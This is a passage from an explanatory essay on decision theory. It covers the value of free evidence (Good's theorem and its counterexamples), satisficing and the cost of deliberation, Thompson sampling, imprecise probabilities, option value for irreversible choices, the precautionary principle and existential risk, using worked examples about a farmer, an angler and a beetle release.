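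Good's answer was that we can expect to choose better with more evidence. Others had reached similar results before him, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note from the 1920s, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and the American statistician L. J. Savage in 1954.

The farmer's table shows how the proof works. Without the survey, she has to pick one row, "drill" or "don't drill", and take its total. With the survey, she can pick the better number in each column. The better number in a column is at least as large as the number in any row she might have picked, so when she adds up the columns she cannot get less. If f(j, k) is what act j contributes when the evidence turns out to be k, then

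Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal when the same act is best whatever the evidence, as with the 80% survey. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this with taxation. A government that chooses the best tax rates for each state will raise national income at least as much as one that must use the same rates everywhere.

Good's theorem is about averages, so a particular person can still be unlucky. There is a 7% chance that the water is there but the 90% survey misses it, in which case the farmer gives up a well worth 100. The theorem also doesn't imply that people should gather evidence for as long as possible because, as Ahmed and Salow stress, evidence is free only if gathering it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunity.

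The proof relies on several further assumptions:

- The person has one definite credence in each hypothesis and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.
- She is certain that she will still choose in that way after looking. She is also certain that she will update by conditionalisation, which means adopting the credences she had beforehand on the supposition that the new evidence was true.
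- Looking doesn't change how good or bad the outcomes would be.
- Looking doesn't affect the facts on which her success depends.
- She can tell exactly what she has learned.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation of the fourth assumption with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check.

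Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. If she first reads a summary that names the murderer, she will enjoy the novel less. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, count such evidence as costly, because knowing the ending reduces the value of reading the book. On their view, Good's theorem still holds but applies to fewer cases.

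Acquiring information can also leave someone worse off because of how other people respond. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, credit the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. If the farmer rents her field and the owner sees a surveyor working on it, he may raise the rent.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample concerns the last assumption. A clock has one hand and sixty unmarked positions, and a person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position. If it points at 53, she learns only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers her two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the number is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before looking, she has a credence of 0.5 in each and should refuse both bets. But if she looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three remaining positions are even. If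 she thinks the three equally likely, she will bet on even and lose. Likewise, when the number is even, she will bet on odd and lose. She can foresee this, so she does better not to look.

Ahmed and Salow argue that she cannot escape by picking the middle of the three positions, because she can't tell exactly which three her evidence leaves open and so doesn't know which is the middle one. Their example also depends on her treating the three positions as about equally likely. If she gave the true position a credence of 0.8 after a glance, she would win her bets.

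People who avoid risk more than expected-utility theory allows may have another reason to avoid free evidence. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye describes two lotteries that both pay nothing half the time. In the other half, the safe lottery pays 1 or 2, and the risky one pays 4 two times in three and loses 1 otherwise. A sufficiently cautious person prefers the safe lottery now, but would switch to the risky one if she learned that the zero payoff was ruled out. She now thinks that switch unwise, so she would rather not find out. Ye's remedy is to follow the plan that looks best in advance. Someone who is certain she will do that has no reason to avoid free evidence.

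None of this gives the farmer a reason to turn down a free survey of her own land, but it does matter to someone who expects to misuse what she learns, such as an investor who knows she panics whenever she checks her shares.

### The cost of thinking

Skyrms argues that Good's result also applies when a person learns by thinking, without observing anything new, as long as she regards the coming change in her credences as learning. She can regard it that way only if her present credence equals the average of the credences she might end up with. If thinking took no time or effort, she should therefore always think before she acts.

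But thinking takes time and effort. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a simple version of the problem. An agent has to predict whether a share price will go up or down, and it gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Before predicting, it can deliberate as many times as it likes. Each round gives it some evidence for one answer but subtracts from its total. Deliberating is then much like hiring one unreliable surveyor after another, and there is a best point at which to stop.

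Finding that point also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick a figure straight away or first choose a method for calculating it. But there are many methods, so she could also think about how to choose among them, and about how to do that thinking. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that each new level of reasoning about costs adds its own costs. The higher levels aren't necessarily easier, either. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that several problems of choosing what to deliberate about are computationally hard.

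If a person had to find the best way of deciding before she decided anything, she would never begin. In practice everyone stops somewhere. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* describes the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

### Settling for good enough

The American social scientist Herbert Simon suggested in the 1950s that people often choose by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. In Thorstad's example, a traveller wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles of her conference, with at least three stars and breakfast included. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions.

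She may end up with a worse room than she could have had. If an excellent room costs $100 but is six miles away, she will pass it over, and she might then book a mediocre one for $149. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two side by side.

A simple example shows why satisficing can still be sensible. Suppose the rooms in a city are worth anything from 0 to 100 to her, with every value equally likely, and viewing each room takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of 2 on the same scale. The table gives her average results if she takes the first room worth at least a given amount.

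| Least she will accept | Rooms she looks at | Value of the room | Value after the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 98 | 50 | 99 | −1 |

She does best by accepting any room worth 80 or more. If she has found a room worth 80, looking at one more gives her a 0.2 chance of finding a better one, worth 10 more on average. Another look is therefore worth 2, which is what it costs.

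Any standard between 60 and 90 leaves her at most 5 worse off than the best one. She would therefore gain little by working out the best standard, and even less by working out how much effort to put into that. This is a good practical reason to stop the regress early, but only if she has some idea of what the rooms are like. If no room in the city is worth more than 70, a traveller who insists on 80 will search forever.

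Researchers have also derived satisficing from the time and effort that thinking takes. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, studied a game in which players choose among six gambles. Each gamble's payoff depends on which of four outcomes occurs, and players pay a fee for each payoff they uncover. The researchers used a computer program to search for the strategies that earned most after fees. In some versions, it was best to uncover payoffs only for the most probable outcome and stop at the first one that was high enough. When the stakes were higher, it was better to uncover more. The 2,368 people who played used similar strategies but generally gathered too little information.

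In this study, a computer worked out the strategy for how to think, and the cost of running it was not deducted from the winnings. A real-life player has to find a good strategy without that help, perhaps by trial and error or by copying someone else.

### Judging the choice or the way of choosing

Simon judged a decision by how the person made it. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it "is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". If satisficing is an appropriate way to choose a hotel, then a traveller who satisfices acts rationally even when it leads them to book the worse of two rooms.

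Later theorists extended this approach to the regress and tried to show that deliberation about deliberation comes to an end. Barton Lipman argued in 1991 that adding levels of deliberation eventually leads to a decision problem that already includes all of a person's options, and that she should do whatever is best in that problem. Philippe Mongin looked for conditions under which deliberating at any higher level would lead to the same act, so that she could simply do it. Thorstad doubts that these endless hierarchies have much to do with the problems people face. Each further level takes more effort to work through, and the extra levels soon add very little.

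Thorstad also objects to judging an act only by the thinking that led to it. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They may be right to trust quick answers in general, since checking every one would take too long. But if someone bet on 10 cents, it would be odd to call the bet rational just because she had a sensible policy about when to check. Thorstad prefers separate judgments of the act, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate.

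Computer scientists have proposed judging an agent's whole way of working. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* discusses bounded optimality, a standard under which a program is good if it does as well in its environment as any program could on the same machine. The program doesn't need to prove this about itself, which avoids a regress. A person could meet a similar standard by having good habits, even if she had never compared them with the alternatives. But the standard doesn't help someone who wonders whether her habits are good.

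Thorstad's separation seems the most useful of these replies for a person acting on a provisional belief. It lets her say that she was right to stop thinking when she did but still chose badly. She then has a reason to correct the choice without giving up the policy.

### Choosing from one sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out how little thinking might be enough. In their model, a person cannot read off her credences directly, so she imagines ways things might turn out, and more probable ones come to mind more often. They call each imagined case a sample. A driver going to the airport might picture the traffic on the bridge and in the tunnel, see which route is faster each time, and take the one that was faster in most of the samples.

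Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 that the bridge is faster. If she draws one sample, she has a 0.7 chance of picking the bridge and a 0.3 chance of picking the tunnel, so her chance of picking the faster route is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58. If she draws three samples and follows the majority, that chance rises by only about three percentage points, to about 0.61. With unlimited thought, she would always take the bridge and her chance of being right would be 0.7.

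Whether those samples are worth drawing depends on how long they take compared with acting. Suppose she faces a long series of such choices, earns 1 for each correct one and nothing for the others, and wants to earn as much as possible per hour. Three samples beat one only if acting takes more than about 34 times as long as drawing a sample. If acting takes less than about six times as long, guessing at random earns more than either.

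Those figures assume that a wrong choice loses her only time. If she also loses 1 for every wrong choice, three samples beat one once acting takes about 3.8 times as long as drawing a sample, so a modest penalty for errors is enough to make a little more thought worthwhile.

Vul and colleagues treated every level of difficulty as equally likely, from questions with an obvious answer to questions that are a coin toss, rather than assuming a credence of 0.7. When a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, one sample was best whenever acting took less than ten times as long as sampling. They found much the same for choices among up to 32 options, though with many options and very quick samples it could be best to draw as many as 75. Since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, they guess that a ratio of about ten is realistic for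 laboratory tasks, but they call this speculation.

Vul and colleagues were trying to explain why people's answers to some questions are accurate on average but vary widely from person to person. When psychologists asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes, the typical answer was close to the best estimate from real baking times. But individual answers varied about as much as the baking times did, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes. Vul and colleagues also compared 25 earlier experiments and found that people acted as if they drew more samples when there was more to gain (a correlation of 0.61).

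The model applies only when there are further choices on which to use the time saved, but the farmer has only one field. If she decided from a single sample, she would drill 70% of the time, and her expected utility would be 0.7 × 55 = 38.5. She should obviously think for another few minutes, because 38.5 is 16.5 less than she would get by thinking until it was clear that drilling was the better bet, a larger difference than a perfect survey would make.

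The model also treats every right answer as equally good and every wrong one as equally bad. Vul and colleagues discuss Russian roulette as a case where this fails. Someone who imagines one pull of the trigger will imagine an empty chamber five times out of six and may conclude that the game is safe. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could protect themselves by giving extreme outcomes more attention than their probability alone would justify, which might work for dangers people already know about.

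### Acting in order to learn

The farmer gets evidence from her surveyor before she acts, but often people can get evidence only by acting. They then have to weigh what an act brings them now against what they will learn from it. Decision theorists call this a trade-off between exploiting what one knows and exploring.

Suppose an angler catches a fish on half of her days at a familiar lake. She has heard of a new lake, which is either good, with a fish on 80% of days, or bad, with a fish on 20%. Her credence that it is good is 0.4, so she expects (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44 fish from a day there, compared with 0.5 at the old lake. If she always goes where she expects to catch more, she will calculate correctly each day but never visit the new lake. Her credence will stay at 0.4 for the rest of her life, even if the lake is good and she is missing 0.3 fish a day.

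A single visit would lose her 0.06 fish on average. If she caught something there, her credence that the lake was good would rise to about 0.73, and she could then expect about 0.64 fish a day by going back. If she caught nothing, her credence would fall to about 0.14 and she would return to the old lake. Averaged over both results, the visit would add 0.06 fish to her expected catch on each later day. One more day would therefore make up the loss, and if she has ten days left after the visit, she can expect to be 0.54 fish ahead. She has less reason to explore when she has fewer days left.

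With many lakes and many days, this sort of planning becomes very laborious, because each visit affects what it will be worth learning next. In 1933 the American researcher William R. Thompson proposed a much easier method, now called Thompson sampling. Each day, the angler does the following:

1. She draws a hypothesis at random, giving each one a chance equal to her credence in it. At first she has a 0.4 chance of drawing "the new lake is good".
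2. She does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, so she goes to the new lake if she drew "good" and to the old lake if she drew "bad".
3. She sees whether she catches anything.
4. She updates her credences and starts again the next day.

Each fish she catches at the new lake multiplies the odds that the lake is good by four, and each day there without one divides them by four. If the lake is good, the fish will eventually far outnumber the blank days, and she will go there nearly every day. Even if an unlucky start has pushed her credence down to 0.06, she will still go about one day in seventeen, which gives her more chances to discover the mistake. If the lake is bad, she will visit it less and less. She explores less as she becomes more certain, without having to decide when to stop.

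On the days she goes to the new lake, she acts as if a claim were true even though she may well think it false. In Cohen's terms, she accepts it as a premise for one day. Unlike a researcher who endorses a theory through years of setbacks, she draws a hypothesis again the next morning, and an unsuccessful day makes her less likely to draw the same one.

Like Vul and colleagues' driver, the angler chooses on the basis of one sample. This leaves the driver worse off because each of her choices is separate and she learns nothing from the worse route. But when the angler chooses the lake that seems worse, she gets evidence she can use for years. Choosing from one sample can therefore be useful to someone who faces the same question repeatedly, even if it looks careless in a single decision.

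Thompson sampling keeps exploring even when learning is no longer useful. On the last day of her last holiday, the angler would still have a 0.4 chance of going to the new lake if her credence that it is better were 0.4. The method also does not account for danger. If the road to the new lake were likely to kill her, nothing she could learn from the trip would make up for the risk, so irreversible mistakes need separate treatment. Finally, the method cannot correct an error if the truth is not among her hypotheses. If the new lake is good only in spring and she never thinks of that, she may fish there all summer and decide that it is bad.

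### When the probabilities are missing

The main objection to these calculations, as with the merchant's voyage, is that people often lack credences they can justify. The farmer may have no idea whether the chance of water is nearer 0.5 or 0.9. If she picks 0.7 because it is halfway between them, her answers will be exact but based on a number she made up.

Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, considers what to do when the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one, as when two defensible reviews of the same medical research disagree. One approach is to repeat the usual calculation for every probability in the range. If the chance of water is between 0.5 and 0.9, the expected utility of drilling is between 25 and 85. Since it is always positive, the farmer should drill if she has to choose now. The perfect survey is worth between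 5 and 25, so she should buy it if it costs 3 and refuse it if it costs 30. She doesn't need a more exact credence for either decision. The method fails to settle whether she should buy the survey only when the price is between 5 and 25.

If the range of possible chances is wider, say from 0.2 to 0.9, the expected utility of drilling runs from −20 to 85, and the farmer needs a further rule to decide whether to drill. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Under this rule, she would not drill. But a perfect survey is worth at least 5 at every credence in that range, so she should still buy one if it costs less than 5.

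The choice of rule also affects what evidence is worth. Suppose she has to guess which of two fields has water, and the chance that it is the first lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A right guess is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. If she used any single credence in that range, a perfect survey would be worth at most 50 to her. If she follows the cautious rule, either guess is worth 20 in the worst case, while the survey guarantees her 100, so the survey is worth 80 to her. Iskandar recommends reporting both kinds of figure, so that readers can tell which conclusions depend on an unsupported choice of probability.

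Good's guarantee can also fail for someone with a range of credences. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a marble from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The chance of black is one half, so the bet has an expected utility of 1 and you should take it.

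Now suppose you can find out for free which urn the coin picked. Whichever it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any mixture. If you follow the cautious rule, you will then refuse the bet and get nothing. You can predict this, so you would pay almost 1 to avoid finding out which urn it was.

Most people would think that absurd, since the name of the urn is no reason to refuse the bet. Bradley and Steele agree that a rule requiring people to pay for ignorance is irrational. They favour a more permissive rule, which lets a person choose any option that no other option clearly beats. This rule never obliges her to pay to avoid the evidence, though it still allows her to. Ye's advice to follow the best advance plan would also work here. Before hearing anything, you can see that planning to bet whichever urn is named has an expected utility of 1,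 and you can then follow that plan.

The objection therefore matters little when every reasonable credence leads to the same decision. But if reasonable credences lead to different decisions and a mistake would be serious, someone who insists on a single number is mostly hiding the problem from herself.

People can also be unsure about the stakes. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and quarrel over it. Each thinks that anything one gains the other must lose, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni prove that working out one's options and values more finely has positive expected utility under broad conditions. They assume that a person's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations she might reach by thinking about it, and that she may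 discover a difference she had not noticed. Their formula does not account for the time this takes, so she has to subtract that herself.

One suggestion is to group all the options a person has not thought of into a single catch-all option, but she still has to put a value on it without knowing what it contains. A farmer who has never considered piping water from the river can calculate exactly what a survey of her field is worth and still spend her money on the wrong thing.

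## When a mistake cannot be undone

An angler who wastes a day at a bad lake can go back to her old one the next morning. People have a better reason to wait when an act is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects or that undoing them would be very difficult or expensive.

Suppose a weed is spreading across an island, and the farmers could release a beetle that eats it. They think there is a 0.6 chance that the beetle eats nothing else, in which case they will gain 10 a year. Otherwise it will eat their crops too, and they will lose 12 a year. Once the beetles have bred, nobody will be able to get rid of them.

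For simplicity, we count only the next two years. Releasing the beetles now has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 12) = 1.2 a year, or 2.4 in all, compared with 0 for never releasing them. Now suppose a neighbouring island with the same crops released the beetle this spring, and the farmers will hear by winter how it went. If they wait, they will release the beetle next year only if it is harmless, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. They should therefore wait, even though the beetle is probably harmless and waiting will probably lose them a good year.

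### The value of keeping an option open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in 1974, using the example of a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers whether planners should cut through public forests to build a ring road around Paris. In both cases people may find out later what the forest is worth, but they can act on that knowledge only if the forest is still standing.

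Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares two ways of valuing a decision to leave the land alone for now. A planner can replace each uncertain future benefit with its expected value and choose today what to do in both periods. Or she can allow for the fact that she will know more before she has to choose again. Fisher defines option value as the difference between the two results. For the farmers, if B is what the beetles would bring in the second year and E stands for expected value, it is

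E[max(0, B)] − max(0, E[B]) = 6 − 1.2 = 4.8.

This is the 0.4 chance that waiting will save the farmers from losing 12. The formula has the same form as Good's theorem on free evidence, so option value can never be negative. But the farmers can use the evidence only if they have not yet released the beetles.

Expected-utility theory gives the right answer if the farmers include "wait, then decide" among their options, rather than comparing only releasing the beetle with doing nothing. Fisher admits that he and generations of other analysts left out the option to wait when they used expected values. Henry proved that people who leave it out make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't dislike risk. If the farmers ignore that option, they will release the beetle when their credence that it is harmless is above about 0.55, but the threshold should be about 0.71 if they can wait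 for news.

Above that threshold the farmers should go ahead, even though waiting still has some option value. At a credence of 0.9, releasing the beetle now is worth 15.6 and waiting is worth 9. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives investors the general rule that they should go ahead only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. At a credence of 0.6, the farmers would give up 1.2 by waiting a year and gain information worth 4.8. At 0.9, they would give up 7.8 for information worth 1.2.

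The longer the beetles will affect the farmers, the stronger their reason to wait. Over ten years, releasing the beetle now would be worth 12, and waiting a year would be worth 54. Even if the news took seven years to arrive, waiting would be worth 18.

All this applies to choices that are all or nothing. Proving a similar result for someone who can choose how much to commit requires further conditions, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised.

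### When waiting brings no news

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. The farmers can learn without releasing the beetle only because of the neighbouring island. If nobody else grew their crops, waiting would teach them nothing, and next year they would face the same gamble with one year left instead of two. Waiting would then be worth 1.2, compared with 2.4 for releasing the beetle now.

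Now suppose they can buy a kind of beetle that dies every winter. Releasing it this year has an expected value of 1.2. They can then see what it eats and buy more next year only if it is harmless, which adds an expected 6, for a total of 7.2. The table shows the value of each choice in all four cases.

| Can they undo the release? | How they would find out | Release now | Wait a year | Better choice |
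|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | News comes anyway | 7.2 | 6 | Release |
| Yes | Only by releasing the beetle | 7.2 | 1.2 | Release |
| No | News comes anyway | 2.4 | 6 | Wait |
| No | Only by releasing the beetle | 2.4 | 1.2 | Release |

With these numbers, waiting is better only if the farmers cannot undo the release and will learn what they need to know while they wait. So a person who puts off an irreversible decision should be able to say what she expects to learn, and from whom.

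The last row depends on release having a positive expected value. If a harmful beetle would lose the farmers 20 a year instead of 12, the expected value would be −2 a year. If they expected no new information, they should not release a permanent beetle this year or next. But a beetle that dies in winter would still be worth trying, because they would risk one bad year for a 0.6 chance of a good second year. Its expected value over the two years is −2 + 6 = 4.

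Most acts fall between these extremes. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that people can restore even a lost forest, so the question is usually how much putting things right would cost. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that every act is irreversible in a trivial sense, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Suppose the farmers could kill off a harmful beetle with a spray, for which they would pay up to 12 next year. If news is on its way from the other island, they should release the beetle now only if the spray costs less than 3. Even a fairly modest cost of undoing a mistake can make waiting better.

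### The precautionary principle

Governments have addressed irreversible harm in many laws and treaties, usually under the name of the precautionary principle. In the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, they agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

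A weak version of the precautionary principle allows a government to act on incomplete evidence, but the government still has to decide when the evidence is good enough and what to do. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks no reasonable person could object to this version, but he still finds it useful because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

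Other versions are much stronger. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that the people proposing an activity should have to prove it safe. Sunstein reports four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart has distinguished:

- Regulators may act against a serious risk although the science is uncertain.
- They should leave a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
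- They should require the best available technology for an activity that might do serious harm, unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
- They should ban such an activity unless its supporters can show this.

Under the last version, the farmers could not release the beetle even if they were 95% sure it was harmless. The argument from option value supports a milder rule. When better evidence is on its way, the farmers should require a credence of 0.71 instead of 0.55, which is still far from proof. Gollier and Treich (2003) also connect precaution with option value in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, and work out when the principle makes economic sense.

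### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". If a possible serious harm is enough to rule out an action, it will often rule out the precaution as well. A regulator who demands more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die while they wait for it. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that strict limits on arsenic would make some water companies close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic.

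He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, they tend to assume that nature is kind, and they worry most about dangers they can easily picture. The farmers can easily picture beetles stripping a field of wheat, and may think less about the neighbour who will lose her farm to the weed if they wait.

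The harm from delay can be irreversible too. If a government makes power companies replace their equipment to slow climate change and the warming turns out to be mild, nobody will get the money back. But some greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, so waiting for better evidence allows an irreversible buildup to continue. Richard Posner, an American judge, compared modest cuts in emissions now to buying an option to stop the warming later at a lower cost. But Fisher thought it unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty was a reason to spend sooner or to hold back.

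Doing nothing does not always keep options open. If the redwoods are left alone this year, the authorities can still choose next year whether to cut or preserve them. But people who wait to see how bad a leak gets may lose the chance to save the ceiling. Anyone using the argument from option value first has to work out which choice leaves more options open, and sometimes each choice closes off something different.

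Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposes his own precautionary principle, under which regulators who don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He would also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

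### What defenders of precaution reply

Some defenders say Sunstein's problem is less common than he suggests, because the risks on the two sides are often unequal. In the post *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, the Center for Progressive Reform gives the example of offshore oil. If people used less energy, companies could drill fewer wells. Drilling risks catastrophic and irreversible harm, while saving energy carries no appreciable risk. This is a good reply where such an alternative exists, but it is less helpful to the drug regulator, whose decision could harm seriously ill patients either way.

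In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel defends the principle but finds most of the existing replies inadequate. One reply is to ignore any risk for which there is too little evidence. That removes far-fetched objections to a precaution, but the regulator still can't choose if there is enough evidence of risk both with and without the precaution. Another reply, from the philosopher Per Sandin, is that a precaution is always against something specific. On this view, a surgeon who gives a patient antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are irrelevant in that context. Steel answers that anyone deciding how surgeons should use antibiotics needs to consider resistant bacteria.

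The philosopher Stephen Gardiner suggests developing the precautionary principle from a core case, in which people should follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limits the rule to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, every alternative to the precaution might lead to catastrophe, and the precaution is sure to prevent it and requires giving up very little. Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution in such easy cases, so they give no guidance on harder ones.

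In harder cases, the rules that people associate with precaution can lead to different choices. Minimax regret, an alternative to maximin, means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best result is smallest. Suppose the farmers have one year left and no idea of the probabilities, and that releasing the beetle would lose them 8 if it is harmful and gain them 10 if it is harmless. Under maximin they should not release it, since their worst result would then be 0 instead of −8. Under minimax regret they should release it, because they could fall short by 10 if they don't and only by 8 if they do.

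Steel answers that a precaution should be proportionate to the threat, which he takes to require consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that regulators may not justify a precaution with a version of the principle that would also count against it. Efficiency means that they should choose the cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test.

Suppose a regulator wants to ban anything that might do irreversible harm. She cannot use that rule to ban nuclear power if the country would burn coal instead, because burning coal might do irreversible harm too. She could try a narrower rule, such as replacing a technology when there is scientific evidence that it does irreversible harm and a feasible substitute exists. She would then have to check the substitute against the same rule.

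This deals with paralysis better than the other replies, because she has to examine her own remedy as strictly as the thing she wants to ban. It may still leave her with two rules that both pass the test but require different actions. She will probably have to choose between them by comparing how likely and how bad the harms are, which is what Sunstein wanted her to do in the first place.

### Disasters that nobody could learn from

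The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to deal with epidemics, droughts and car accidents by suffering many of them and changing what they did. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, since "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". People have to foresee such disasters and pay to prevent them before the first one happens.

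The earlier arguments for long-run correction assume that the inquirer survives her mistakes, but even a small risk of death adds up if she keeps taking it. Someone who takes a 1 in 100 risk of death will probably survive it once, but her chance of surviving it a hundred times is only about 37%.

The objection about delay applies here too. Bostrom counts it as an existential disaster if humanity survives but can never develop further, so permanently banning a technology could itself cause one. He also warns in a footnote that strong versions of the precautionary principle can easily become "unreasonably simplistic". A temporary ban leaves more options open, but people might need the technology in the meantime, for instance to deflect an asteroid. If there is a risk of extinction either way, people can only try to work out which risk is smaller.

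Critics of precaution add that people who stop experimenting stop learning. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. A doctor whose transfusion killed a patient could treat the next patient differently, but human extinction would leave nobody to apply the lesson.

A better answer to Bostrom is that people can sometimes learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. He accepts that small meteor impacts help us estimate the chance of a large one. He also describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus is harmless to people, but the accident led scientists to suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

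Bostrom was more worried that the researchers had quickly published their results for anyone to read. He also says most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Smaller trials can reduce guesswork, but some dangers may appear only at full scale. For those, people have to rely on theory and whatever safeguards they can prepare in advance.

### Making an act easier to undo

People can often change an irreversible act so that a mistake would do less harm. Suppose no other island has tried the beetle, but a tenth of the farmland lies on an islet that beetles cannot leave. The farmers release the permanent kind there first. If it is harmless, they gain 1 this year and 10 next year, when they release it everywhere. If it is harmful, they lose 1.2 each year, and only on the islet. Starting on the islet has an expected value of (0.6 × 11) − (0.4 × 2.4) = 5.64, compared with 2.4 for releasing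 the beetle everywhere this year.

In exchange, they give up nine tenths of the first year's benefit if the beetle turns out to be harmless. If their credence that it is harmless is above about 0.71, this expected loss is too large, and they should release the beetle everywhere straight away.

A pilot can also miss harm. If some of the island's crops don't grow on the islet, the trial might detect only half of the harmful cases, and its value would fall to 3.48. That is still better than a full release, unless the farmers also have to spend more than about 1.08 on boats and inspectors.

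Another way is to commit in stages. In *An Irreversible Investment Problem with a Learning-by-Doing Feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues study an investor who can put money into a project of unknown value a little at a time, and who learns faster the more she has invested. They prove that under some conditions her best strategy is to invest gradually. This works for a chain of shops, where each new branch earns money and gives evidence of how the next might do. It is less useful for a bridge, which can't carry traffic until it is finished.

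People can also pay for the ability to reverse a decision. In finance, as Sunstein describes, investors buy the right to abandon a project or scale it back. The table of the farmers' choices shows roughly what such a right is worth. If they can learn about the beetle only by releasing it, they should pay up to 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.8 extra for the kind that dies in winter. If news is coming from another island, they should pay no more than 7.2 − 6 = 1.2 extra, because they could wait instead.

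Keeping your options open can sometimes create problems for other people. Sunstein gives the example of a judge who decides only the case in front of her and leaves the wider question for later. She can still change her mind about that question, but other people have to make decisions without knowing the answer.

Being able to undo an act makes it safer only if people will actually undo it when it goes wrong. Suppose a free spray could kill the permanent beetles, but the island council had to agree to use it, and councillors who had backed the release might refuse to admit their mistake. If news is coming from the other island anyway, releasing the beetles now is better than waiting only if the council is more than 75% likely to spray them if they turn out to be harmful. Medical regulators face a similar difficulty when they approve a drug provisionally, and a later section covers how often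 they withdraw drugs that fail.

An expiry date can help because it ends an act unless someone decides to continue it. If the council buys the beetles that die in winter, it has to vote to buy more, and it can stop by doing nothing. But a good policy can also lapse because nobody gets round to renewing it, and people are reluctant to build on something that may soon end. A farmer might not pay for a barn to store her larger harvest if the council could decide next spring not to buy beetles. And if the beetles turn out to eat wheat, winter will kill them too late to save that year's crop.

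## Whether people deliberate too long or too little

The farmers who wait for news from another island have a good reason to delay their decision, but people also delay when no news is coming. At other times they commit without checking what they could easily have found out. Advice to act sooner on provisional beliefs will usually help if most people wait too long, but will usually make things worse if most people rush.

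Researchers have found evidence of both too much and too little deliberation. The best-known evidence that people wait too long comes from an experiment in which they tossed coins to decide whether to leave a job or partner.

### Letting a coin decide

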